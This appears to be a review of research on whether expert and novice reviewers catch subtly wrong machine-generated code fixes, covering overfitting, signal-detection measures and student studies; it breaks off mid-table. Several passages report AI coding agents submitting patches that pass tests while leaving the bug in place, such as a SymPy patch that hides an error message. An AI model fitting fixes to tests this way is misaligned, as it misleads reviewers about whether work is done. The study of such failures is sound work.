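# How reviewer expertise affects the detection of subtly wrong machine-generated code fixes

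## What makes a machine-generated fix subtly wrong, and what must a reviewer do to notice?

Automated program repair software generates patches, or fixes, which are proposed changes to source code meant to remove a bug or a vulnerability (a bug that an attacker can exploit). Older repair tools search through small edits or fill in templates, while newer ones use a language model. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a repository (a project's full set of files), edit those files, run tests and submit changes. Some machine-generated patches pass every available test and are still wrong.

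Usually a person then decides whether to accept the patch. That person may be a student, a junior developer, an engineer with twenty years of practice, a security specialist or the maintainer who wrote the surrounding code. Studies of which reviewers notice bad patches have conflicting results. People do differ, but the studies also measure different things, and noticing is harder to measure than it sounds.

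### From bug to pull request

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the classic procedure, generate-and-validate. The tool starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing ones represent behaviour that the repair must preserve. The tool estimates which lines are at fault, changes them and reruns the tests. GenProg, one of the tools they studied, concentrates on lines that the failing tests execute, and makes edits by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the same program. It repeats this until a version passes every test or time runs out.

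A coding agent goes through a similar loop, but it gets a description of the problem in ordinary language and often no test for it, so it may write its own. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies, that the agent's test and patch can contain the same misreading of the problem.

The patch then typically goes to the project as a pull request, a code change that someone reviews before it is merged. The reviewer sees the diff (the lines removed and added, with a little code around them), some explanation, and the test results. *What Can Program Repair Learn From Code Review?* (Endres, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisations add automated checks, checklists and more than one reviewer to this step, and reports that many want reviewers who know the code base. The tests have already removed the obvious failures,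 so the remaining patches look fine by the one measure the reviewer gets without effort.

### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

A plausible patch passes all available tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the defect and preserves the intended behaviour for all relevant inputs. A partially correct patch achieves part of the repair, but researchers define the term differently, so it means little without the definition used in a given study.

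A correct patch can differ from the one the project's own developer wrote. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automatic patch checking, requires a patch to be "semantically equivalent" to the developer's intended fix, meaning that it must behave the same way. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which had different code from the developer's version. A reviewer who rejects every patch that differs from the fix they had in mind will therefore reject some correct ones.

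Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong. Such a patch overfits the test suite. Smith and colleagues measured overfitting on 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from a beginners' programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one by the instructor and one that the researchers built mostly by automatic generation. The tools repaired programs against the first suite, and the researchers then ran the second. For both of the main tools, the median patch that passed every test in the first suite passed only 75% of those in the second. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break things than to fix them. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and the tools did no worse, so overfitting is not peculiar to machines. These programs are tiny, so the 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for larger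 ones.

Coding agents still produce patches that pass the available tests but are wrong. Wu and colleagues tested language models on 449 repair tasks, first running their patches on machine-generated tests and then running those that passed on withheld tests. Of the patches that passed the first round, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33%) failed the second. When the models could revise their patches against the visible tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so these rates are poor guides to current agents. But regardless of the model, any check used to select a patch can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

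*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines agents' patches for real Python projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, which runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. They also generated tests to distinguish the agents' patches from the human ones, and found different behaviour in 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but they remained uncertain about the other 51 even though they had the issue, the human fix and a test that exposed the difference.

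In one of their examples, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with evaluation switched off, although the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. With the patch, the error disappears and the tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points that really do have imaginary coordinates. The bug was in how the check used a function called `im()`, which with evaluation off returns something that counts as true for any input. The diff doesn't show this, so a reviewer has to open the definition of `im()`, elsewhere in the repository, to learn that the patch removes the error message without fixing its cause.

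### A worked example: the file path

Suppose a web server is allowed to serve only files in the folder `/srv/site`. When a visitor asks for `logo.png`, the server opens `/srv/site/logo.png`. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for `../secret.txt` makes the server open `/srv/site/../secret.txt`, which is `/srv/secret.txt`, outside the folder. This weakness is called path traversal.

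A repair tool proposes a one-line patch that deletes `../` from the request. The test requests `../secret.txt`, which the patch turns into `secret.txt`. The server finds no such file in its own folder and refuses the request, so the test passes.

The line deletes `../` once, however. A visitor who asks for `../../secret.txt` loses the first `../` and keeps the second:

| Request | After the patch | File the server opens |
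|---|---|---|
| `../secret.txt` | `secret.txt` | `/srv/site/secret.txt` (does not exist) |
| `../../secret.txt` | `../secret.txt` | `/srv/secret.txt` (forbidden) |

MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes almost the same mistake among its examples. The Perl code there is missing a single letter, the `g` that makes a substitution apply to every match.

A sharp reviewer might ask for that letter and then approve the result, which would still be wrong. Removing both instances of `../` from MITRE's example string, `.../...//`, leaves a new `../`. Checking how the path begins also fails, because `/srv/site/../secret.txt` begins with `/srv/site/` but points outside that directory.

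The correct repair joins the request to the folder name and resolves the full path, instead of editing the text of the request. It uses a function such as `realpath`, which works out every `../` and follows symbolic links (entries that point to a file somewhere else). It checks that the result lies inside `/srv/site` only after resolving the path. The check must compare whole folder names, or `/srv/site-private` would count as inside. It now applies to the file the server would open, however the visitor spelled the request.

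The deletion patch is an example of what *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of faulty repairs by language models, calls test-specific heuristic overfitting, which is a narrow rule written to fit the observed failure. Overfitting patches of all kinds made up only 16.38% of the faulty repairs in that study, but they are the ones left for the reviewer after tests filter out the rest.

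The patch has a second fault, which is easier to overlook because it doesn't involve attackers. A web page may legitimately request `docs/../logo.png`, which resolves to `/srv/site/logo.png`. Deleting `../` changes the request to `docs/logo.png`, a different file that may not exist. A security fix must both close the weakness and preserve function, and this patch does neither. A stricter patch that refuses any request containing two dots in a row would stop the `../` attacks, but it would also refuse that harmless link and any file named `notes..txt`. Some security studies would classify such a patch as partially correct.

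Ordinary tests mostly check whether a program works. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a vulnerability as repaired only if a working attack on the original program fails on the patched one. The best of the twelve models it tested met this standard in 5 of 23 cases. The paper also lists incomplete fixes that real projects shipped, including one in PyYAML, a library that reads configuration data, where the remaining flaw later allowed attackers to run code. Replaying the original attack is a better check than running the ordinary tests, but a bad patch can still pass it. In the file-path example, the original attack, `../secret.txt`, fails after the bad patch.

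The reviewer needs to work out what the code must never do and what it must keep doing, then look for an input that breaks either rule. Checking only that the new line does what its author intended is much less work, but a reviewer who stopped there would approve the deletion patch.

### Four outcomes and two measures

A review can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
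| Wrong patch | Error caught | Over-acceptance |
| Correct patch | Under-acceptance | Good fix goes in |

Some studies use "over-reliance" or "over-compliance" to mean over-acceptance. Let H be the share of wrong patches that a reviewer rejects, and F the share of correct patches they reject. H alone is weak evidence that a reviewer can detect wrong patches, since anyone can reach an H of 100% by rejecting everything.

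Some listeners in hearing tests report a tone more readily than others, and psychologists use signal detection theory to separate that readiness from the ability to hear the tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the arithmetic. Applied to patches, the theory assumes that each one leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong patches look worse on average, but the impressions left by wrong and correct patches overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The reviewer rejects any patch that looks worse than some threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells wrong patches from correct ones, measured by the distance between the two curves. Caution is the reviewer's general readiness to reject, which depends on where the threshold sits.

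$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, +0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects wrong and correct patches at the same rate. A negative c means that the reviewer is more cautious and leans towards rejecting patches, while a positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting them.

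Take two reviewers, Ana and Ben.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 20% | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | +0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Ben catches far more wrong patches than Ana, but only because he rejects more patches of every kind. Their d′ is the same, so a study that reported only H would make Ben look like the better reviewer when he isn't.

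Overall accuracy doesn't settle which reviewer is better, because it depends on how many of the patches are wrong. If Ana and Ben each review 100 patches, 20 of them wrong, Ana catches 10 of the wrong ones and rejects 16 good ones, so she is right 74 times. Ben catches 16 and rejects 40 good ones, so he is right 56 times. If 80 of the 100 are wrong and their catch and rejection rates stay the same, Ana is right 56 times and Ben 74. Two experiments on the same people could therefore produce opposite rankings, even with accuracy reported honestly, simply because one used more bad patches. Some of the conflict in the research on expertise may well come from this.

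The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their threshold for calling an item faulty has drifted, but they can still see faults as well as before, so training them to see better would not address the cause.

The measure d′ is independent of caution only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and researchers cannot tell whether they are from accept-or-reject decisions alone. In a small experiment, a participant may also reject every wrong patch, such as four out of four. H is then 100% and z(H) is infinite, so the researchers need a correction or another measure.

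Calculating H and F also requires knowing which patches are wrong. The labels are sometimes mistaken, so a reviewer who disagrees with them is sometimes right. Endres and colleagues cite a re-examination of 187 patches that researchers had informally judged correct, which found that 35 were not. In another study, summarised by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

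Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, either by accepting a suggestion because a machine made it or by ceasing to look because the machine raised no alarm. Patch review can encourage both, since the reviewer sees a tidy fix and a row of passed tests. The bias could appear in either c or d′. If reviewers read as closely as ever but are more willing to accept a patch because a machine wrote it, their threshold shifts, so H and F both fall and c rises. If they skim because the tests passed, they get a poorer impression of each patch, and d′ falls. People don't always favor the machine, however. Endres and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers trusted automated patches more when the label credited a human. Calibration, the match between reviewers' confidence and how often they are right, is a separate matter.

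## How do studies decide who counts as an expert?

Researchers who test whether experts notice more wrong patches than novices have no agreed way of deciding who is an expert. *Measuring Programming Experience* (Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 161 papers on experiments with programmers. Of these, 47 used years of programming, 19 used education and 12 used participants' ratings of themselves. A further 39 papers reported measuring experience but not how, and 45 didn't mention it. Two studies with opposite findings about "experts" may therefore have looked at different kinds of people.

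| Measure | What it captures | What else comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Student or professional | Whether someone programs for a living | Age, pay, motivation, recent teaching |
| Years of programming | Opportunity to practise | Age, years spent on unrelated work |
| Job title | An employer's opinion | Length of service, management duties |
| Self-rated skill | A person's view of their own ability | Confidence, choice of comparison |
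| Test of programming or security knowledge | Performance on similar problems | Speed, language skill, recent teaching |
| Review experience | Practice at reading other people's changes | A habit of verifying, or of approving quickly |
| Knowledge of the project | Understanding of what this code must do | General experience, attachment to one's own code |

The last two measures, reviewing experience and familiarity with the project, aren't among the categories that Feigenspan and colleagues found, but both are directly relevant to patch review. An engineer may have written code for twenty years but rarely reviewed a stranger's. Someone who works on SymPy may already distrust `im()` when evaluation is off, while an equally good programmer who doesn't work on it would have to discover the problem. One objection even holds that outsiders can't judge patches at all.

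### Can students stand in for professionals?

Researchers mostly study students because they are cheap and easy to reach. Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018), in *The Price of Using Students*, counted 1,752 participants in recent experiments from three software engineering journals, and only 139 (8%) were professionals. Papotti's experiment on security patches also used students.

Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo (2015), in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, compared university students with professionals at a software organisation. Both groups wrote code in their usual way and with test-driven development, in which the programmer writes the tests before the code. Neither group did better, apart from minor differences in code quality. The professionals wrote longer but less complex methods (named blocks of code) when they worked as usual, and the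 groups performed similarly when they first used test-driven development. Salman et al. limit their conclusion to carefully scoped experiments on an approach that is new to both groups.

Patch review rarely meets that condition. Most professionals have read many diffs and most students have read few, so the result gives little reason to use students' detection rates to estimate professionals' rates.

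Other researchers defend the use of student participants more broadly. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) concludes that graduate students, and even students finishing a bachelor's degree, are about as proficient as professionals at general programming tasks. Falessi, Juristo and colleagues consulted other researchers for *Empirical software engineering experts on the use of students and professionals* (2018) and concluded that using students is a justifiable simplification in laboratory work.

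Sjøberg and Bergersen wrote their paper in reply. They agree that a plain split into students and professionals is too crude, but they dispute what a tie between the groups shows. Skill varies widely within each group and the ranges overlap, so a small sample will sometimes contain strong students and weak professionals, and the students will then tie or win. (Their skill curves for professionals come from 262 developers in three experiments, but their curves for students are hypothetical.)

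They also worry that a technique may help people at one skill level and harm those at another. One of their earlier experiments found that pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, helped junior developers and hurt senior ones. If AI assistance works like that, the results of an experiment on students would be wrong for senior engineers.

Students sometimes outperform professionals. Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, gave 62 students and 42 professionals bugs to fix in the same Java version of Pac-Man. The students fixed 55.0% of their bugs on average and the professionals 28.2%. But the students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes, while the professionals had six to fix in 45 minutes and were interrupted three times by messages asking about their progress. The gap in the number of bugs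 fixed was much smaller, at about 2.2 per student and 1.7 per professional.

The students had also been through two training sessions and four earlier rounds of bug fixing, and they earned marks for taking part, while the professionals got no reward. At one of the three company sites, the professionals didn't differ significantly from the students. Those professionals averaged 2.5 years in the profession, compared with 6.7 and 10.1 at the other two sites, and a larger share of them had master's degrees. Status, seniority, education, training and working conditions all varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

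Studies can label their participants loosely. *Rocks Coding, Not Development* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) calls its 109 participants "real-world developers". Another team could fairly have called them students, since all of them came from one Beijing university, 102 were in postgraduate programmes, and most had gained their professional experience as interns.

### Years, titles and self-ratings

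Years of experience are easy to count, but they predict performance only moderately. Across their own studies, Sjøberg and Bergersen found a correlation of around 0.30 between experience and performance, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. Falessi and colleagues suggest sorting people into bands of 0–2, 3–5 and more than 5 years, but this loses information because someone with 6 years falls in the same band as someone with 25. Experience that matches the task predicts performance better, so years of Java should predict performance on a Java task better than years of programming in general.

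Studies disagree on whether developers with more years of experience write more secure code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which they did and another in which years of Java experience made no significant difference. In the paper's own experiment, 159 developers from a freelancing site built part of a web application, some with Google's Gemini model and some without AI. The researchers checked each working program for five common weaknesses. One standard deviation of extra programming experience, or about five years, raised the odds of passing a check by 23% according to the paper's main table, though its text also gives 43%. Either way, the full statistical model explained only a small part of the differences between developers.

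Jost and colleagues also classified participants as having security experience or not. Either a degree in IT security or a single course counted as experience, but only 3 people had the degree, while 45 had taken a course or training. Participants with security experience averaged 1.95 out of 5, slightly below the 2.20 average of those without it, and the effect of experience was not significant in the regression. This is weak evidence about security specialists because the experienced group included so few of them.

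Job titles may be a worse guide to expertise than years of experience. Peitek, Bergum and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, cite research in which seniority within companies correlated little with programming skill. They also recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 people reading short pieces of Java code. The usual experience measures predicted speed and correctness poorly, while self-ratings were fairly accurate.

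Feigenspan and colleagues had also found self-ratings useful, in an experiment with 128 students at three German universities. The students filled in a questionnaire and then had 40 minutes for ten tasks, most of which involved working out what a piece of Java would print. The two most useful questions were how experienced students were compared with their classmates and how experienced they were with logic programming, where the programmer states facts and rules instead of steps.

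Asking students to compare themselves with their classmates works within one cohort, but professionals compare themselves with colleagues, so the two groups' answers shouldn't be put on one scale. Biolo's experiment on security fixes has a similar limit, because it counts participants as experts if they rated themselves above the sample's median.

A score that combines several answers can still rest entirely on self-report. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) calculated an expertise score for each of 173 programmers from their own answers to six questions about years of experience, skill and familiarity with the topic. The answers were consistent with one another, but the paper cites earlier work which concluded that neither self-ratings nor years of experience measure expertise reliably. That conclusion conflicts with the two more favourable results above,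 perhaps because classmates are easier to compare than programmers with very different backgrounds.

A short skill test avoids much of the difficulty of deciding who counts as an expert, provided it resembles the real task. Sjøberg and Bergersen describe an experiment in which every participant first made the same change to a separate Java program, and the researchers used those results to adjust the main comparison. For patch review, the equivalent would be judging a few wrong and correct diffs before the main experiment. A quiz on security terms would be weaker, because a person can define path traversal and still approve a faulty patch that removes `../` only once. Jost and colleagues cite a study of 20 students in which understanding security concepts didn't always lead to secure code.

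### How the task can create or hide a difference

*Inferencing into the void* (2018), a commentary in the same debate about students, points out that the tasks and the environment need to be representative as well as the people. The simplest example is task difficulty, because if nearly everyone rejects a wrong patch, or almost no one does, experts and novices will score about the same whatever their skills. Feigenspan and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that only experienced participants could finish in time. That makes sense for testing a questionnaire, but choosing patches the same way would exaggerate how much expertise matters in ordinary review.

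Strict time limits favour fast readers, who are often the experienced ones. But they can also remove experts' advantage if it comes from checks that take time, such as opening the definition of `im()`. Giving reviewers a diff they can't run has a similar effect. A careful reviewer who would normally request `../../secret.txt` and see what happened has to work out the result mentally, so the experiment measures skill at mental simulation but not at testing.

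It also matters whether participants are warned about security. Jost and colleagues asked every participant to pay attention to it. Specialists are useful in an ordinary review partly because they think about attackers without being reminded, and an instruction like this reminds novices to do so too.

Experimenters have limited time with each reviewer, so they will want to include plenty of wrong patches. Reviewers who notice that half the patches are wrong may start rejecting more of them. Professionals may keep the threshold they use at work, where most changes are sound, while students, who have no such habit, adapt to the experiment. The two groups would then differ in how readily they reject patches, even if they were equally good at telling correct patches from wrong ones.

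Asking people to pick the better of two patches removes caution from the result altogether. Under the bell-curve model used for Ana and Ben, a reviewer who sees one wrong and one correct patch picks the correct one with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the reverse of z. Ana and Ben both have a d′ of 0.84, so each picks correctly 72% of the time despite their different thresholds. This is a clean way to measure discrimination, but it doesn't reveal how often either of them would let a wrong patch into a project. If all the patches on offer are wrong and the reviewer must choose one, over-acceptance is certain.

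### Judging, writing and trusting

Only an experiment in which people judge patches measures detection directly. Jost and colleagues measured the security of finished code, which depends on what Gemini proposed, what the developer noticed and what the developer wrote unaided. A developer could score well because Gemini made no mistakes.

Li and colleagues had participants try a programming puzzle alone, then gave them a solution from ChatGPT and let them revise their own. They measured adoption by how similar the final code was to ChatGPT's, and found no significant relation between expertise and similarity. Because every ChatGPT solution was correct, this result isn't evidence that experts accept ChatGPT's code too readily. The researchers call for a repeat with faulty code.

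Stated trust is an even less direct measure of detection, because people with the same trust score can check code carefully or not at all. In the Gemini study, 41 participants said they trusted its suggestions because they could check them, while 24 said they checked because they did not trust it. One participant trusted the code but admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

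### Twenty experts and twenty novices

Suppose 20 experts and 20 novices each judge one wrong patch. Twelve experts reject it (60%) and nine novices do (45%). The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.156$$

The difference of 15 percentage points is about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they call a difference significant, so they would report finding no difference between experts and novices. But the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a 16-point advantage for novices to a 46-point advantage for experts, so the data are compatible with experts being much better.

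If the true rates were 60% and 45%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Finding it four times in five would take roughly 170 people in each group. Giving each person more patches helps, but ten judgements by one reviewer provide less information than one judgement each by ten reviewers, because a person's judgements tend to resemble one another. With no correct patches in the set, even a significant result could reflect greater caution among the experts.

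### When does a study need an interaction test?

Researchers only have to compare experts with novices to show that experts catch more wrong patches. If they want to show that expertise changes the effect of AI assistance, they need four groups, experts and novices with and without the assistance. They must estimate the effect of assistance in experts and in novices, and then test whether the two effects differ (an interaction test).

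It isn't enough that the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. The Gemini study happens to show why, in its average security scores out of 5:

| | No AI | Paid Gemini | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.88 |
| Security experience | 1.81 | 2.00 | 0.19 |

Gemini appears to help people without security experience more than those with it, but the difference could well be chance. A rough calculation from the published variances puts the gain at 2.3 standard errors for people without security experience and 0.7 for those with it. The two gains differ by 0.69, with a standard error of about 0.48, so the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. Jost and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have reduced differences related to security experience, although the two groups scored almost the same without it. Their regression doesn't test this idea because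 it has no interaction term, and they chose the sample size to compare the three AI conditions.

Li and colleagues included an interaction term to test their expectation that explanatory comments in the AI's code would increase adoption more among novices than experts. Comments did increase adoption, but the interaction with expertise was close to zero (p = 0.922). The comments were on correct code, and all participants saw AI solutions, so this result can't show whether expertise changes the effect of assistance itself.

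Interaction tests also need far more people. In the patch example, detecting an interaction of 15 points would take about twice as many people per group and twice as many groups, or roughly 1,360 participants instead of 340.

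## Do students and novices accept more wrong fixes and gain less from right ones?

There is very little direct evidence on whether students and other novices accept more wrong machine-generated fixes than experienced programmers do, and the evidence on whether they benefit less from correct ones is mixed. To show a difference in acceptance, researchers would have to give both groups the same wrong and correct fixes to judge. Most studies of beginners either had no experienced group or didn't record whether anyone accepted a wrong fix.

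### Repairs as hints for students and graders

Yi, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *A Feasibility Study of Using Automated Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*, ran four repair tools on 661 incorrect programs from a beginners' C course in India. The tools fully repaired only 31% of them, so the researchers also allowed partial repairs, which make at least one failing test pass without breaking any test that passed before. They intended partial repairs as hints and didn't expect students to accept them unchanged.

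The researchers then asked students on the course to fix a buggy program that someone else had written. Of the 263 students who submitted a completed program, 123 saw a partial repair in a comment next to the affected lines, and 140 saw no repair. The students who saw a repair tended to take longer.

Thirty-seven of the course's teaching assistants instead graded 43 buggy programs, about half with a suggested repair and half without. With repairs, their average time per program fell from 174 to 135 seconds. The median fell less, from 151 to 134 seconds, so much of the gain came from fewer very slow gradings. The repairs didn't change the marks much. On 30 of the 43 programs, the marks with and without a repair differed by two points or less out of 20.

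Yi and colleagues suggest that the graders' expertise explains the contrast. The repairs often overfitted the tests, and a grader could work back from a narrow repair to the underlying mistake, while the same repair distracted a student. This is plausible, but the students had to produce a working program, while the graders only had to judge how close a program was to being correct. A repair that changes the right line in the wrong way helps a lot with grading but much less with finishing the program. Expertise and task varied together, so the study can't separate their effects.

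*Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, similarly argues that although expert programmers may make use of partial fixes, students rely heavily on feedback being correct. This is an argument for giving students only verified repairs, but it doesn't show how often students accept wrong ones.

### With a prover to check every fix

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern. The researchers gave 25 programmers up to two hours to fix nine buggy programs in the Eiffel language. Ten could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 15 had no AI. The groups had been assigned at random, but four volunteers from the AI group never took part.

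Each program came with contracts, which are formal statements of what the code requires and guarantees. A program prover checked mathematically whether the code met its contract. In one of the easiest tasks, an absolute-value function returned negative numbers unchanged. A fix that worked only for −3 might pass a test, but the prover would reject it.

Overall, the programmers without AI solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. But when Huang and colleagues split the participants by experience, those with less than five years of programming did much better with AI than without it, while more experienced programmers did slightly worse with it.

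Session recordings show how the model could do harm. It proposed a fix that looked reasonable, the programmer tried it, and the prover rejected it. The programmer then adjusted the fix or asked for another, which the prover also rejected. Huang and colleagues call this a hallucination loop. It typically occurred on the two hardest tasks, and nobody with the model solved the hardest one, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list.

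The study concludes that experts can often spot a bad suggestion and that novices are at serious risk from these loops, except that complete novices working on simple bugs can benefit from the model. The less experienced programmers relied on the model more, sending an average of 25 prompts compared with 4.9 for the experienced group, and using its output 10 times compared with 0.9. But only one pasted fix ended up in anyone's final version, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they got.

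Dividing ten AI users by experience leaves only a handful in each group, so one unusually good or bad programmer could change the result. Huang and colleagues decline to do a detailed statistical analysis because the sample is so small, so there is no interaction test of whether experience changed the model's effect.

Anyone who ran the prover also learned that a wrong fix was wrong, so the experiment measures how much time bad suggestions waste, but not whether novices would have noticed them unaided. Novices may have gained from the model partly because the prover caught wrong fixes they would have missed.

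### Stronger and weaker novices

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) argued that AI tools help stronger students and mislead weaker ones. They watched 21 students on a first C++ course write a program that checks whether a user has entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, and 20 finished within the 35 minutes allowed. Some used the tools to write code they had already planned and ignored bad suggestions. Others struggled and often overestimated how well they had done.

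One student began with a sensible plan and accepted a correct loop condition. Copilot then suggested a line that added each number to a total, which the task didn't call for. The student accepted it, went back to create the variable it needed, and kept building on the wrong approach as each new line made the program look closer to finished.

According to the paper, students with difficulties of this kind accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, and the others accepted 24.5%. The averages calculated from the paper's list of participants are 32.5% and 25.1%. They match the published figures only if the student who failed to finish, who had five recorded difficulties, is counted among those who had none. The corrected gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance.

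Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret, because these rates cover both good and bad suggestions. Struggling students may have been less cautious, worse at telling good suggestions from bad, or more in need of help. Prather and colleagues also identified struggling students by watching the sessions and counted "misled by the tool" as a difficulty, so following a bad suggestion could itself put a student in the struggling group.

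Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) studied eight machine learning novices in *Who's the Leader?*. They planted three problems in a script that predicts whether a person has a high income and let participants use ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to find them. They classified each exchange by whether the participant or ChatGPT was leading. Asking about the most important settings for this type of model counted as leading, while asking what was wrong with the code counted as being led.

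Four of the five best performers led in at least half of their exchanges with ChatGPT. Participants over-accepted more often when ChatGPT led and under-accepted more often when they led themselves. The original script scored 0.16 on a scale where higher is better, and the participants' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one participant made it worse.

Participants' scores correlated strongly with their results on a five-question knowledge quiz (r = 0.93), but not with their own ratings of their experience. With eight people, the 95% interval for the quiz correlation is roughly 0.65 to 0.99. Knowledge probably mattered, but nobody did the task without ChatGPT, so the quiz may just predict who is good at debugging. Neither this study nor Prather's shows that weaker novices would have been better off without AI.

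### What beginners see in wrong code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring detection in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*. Their 32 participants had completed one introductory Python course. In each of five tasks, a student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then saw code written by a language model and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs. Half of the code was wrong, and the researchers reminded students that it might contain bugs.

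Students correctly predicted all three intended outputs in 95 of 160 tasks (59%), but all three of the code's actual outputs in only 52 (32.5%). Even when they understood the description, they failed to predict the code's outputs 58% of the time. They also did significantly worse on wrong code than on correct code.

Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the intended output as the code's output when the code did something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, although a student who can't follow the code has little else to write down. Students who repeated the intended output without reading the code would also score well on correct code and badly on wrong code, so the higher scores on correct code don't show that students understood it better.

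When asked what had made the code hard, 18 students mentioned unfamiliar Python features and 13 mentioned library functions they didn't know. Seven had trouble with basic concepts such as recursion. Sixteen had seen code they thought was wrong but whose output they couldn't predict, and ten of them could say exactly where it departed from the description. Those ten might have rejected the code for the right reason in a real review. The 32.5% therefore measures comprehension, and students may detect wrong code more often than that. The study had no experienced group for comparison.

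In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment to test what students do once they know that the code is wrong. The 917 students, on an introductory C course in New Zealand, wrote prompts, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code. When the code was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small planted bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one.

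When the first code a student saw had a planted bug and the student chose to edit it, they got it working without another prompt 92% of the time. The median edit was four characters. For the model's own mistakes, the success rate was 63%. Pădurean and colleagues warn against using these rates to compare difficulty, since they planted bugs only in code that was otherwise correct.

But the students were warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them a failing test. A plausible wrong patch passes its tests, so this experiment doesn't show that students would notice one. It does suggest that repair isn't the main obstacle. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that supports this, in which novices who had located a bug could generally fix it. The paper also says that novices often struggle to recognise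 errors introduced by AI tools, but its own pilot with ten students didn't measure this.

A more direct test would use the same planted bugs without the failing tests. Papotti's experiment, in which master's students judged security patches, is closer to this, but those students are well past their first programming course.

### Which results depend on old models?

All of these studies used tools that newer ones have since surpassed. The repair tools that Yi and colleagues used predate language models. Three of the later experiments used GPT-4o mini, and Zi and colleagues used Code Llama, which was already an older model when they published.

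The age of the models matters most for the results on benefit. A current model would probably solve more of the Eiffel tasks, so programmers would get stuck in loops less often and novices might gain more than they did in 2025. The comprehension results should hold for longer, because a student who doesn't know what `word[::-1]` means will be confused by it whichever model wrote it. Bugs may be harder to see in code from better models, so students' detection could get worse even as the tools improve.

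### Why a novice might accept a wrong fix

Novices may have trouble working out what the code should do, finding an input that breaks it, or rejecting a fix, but researchers have measured only some of these difficulties.

A reviewer who doesn't know what the right answer should be can only judge whether the patch looks reasonable. The student who accepted Copilot's running total was in roughly this position, because their own plan wasn't yet firm when the suggestion replaced it. Consistent with this, Zi and colleagues found that students who had misunderstood the description predicted the code's output correctly in 18% of tasks, compared with 42% for those who had understood it. This is only a correlation, since good programmers are likely to do well at both understanding the description and predicting the output. But a reviewer who knows the intended answer can still mistakenly see it in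 code that does something different.

Finding a counterexample takes several steps. One function in the same study should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. A wrong version reverses the words, sorts them, and reverses each word again:

| Input | Correct output | Output of the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| `["noon", "level"]` | `["level", "noon"]` | `["level", "noon"]` |
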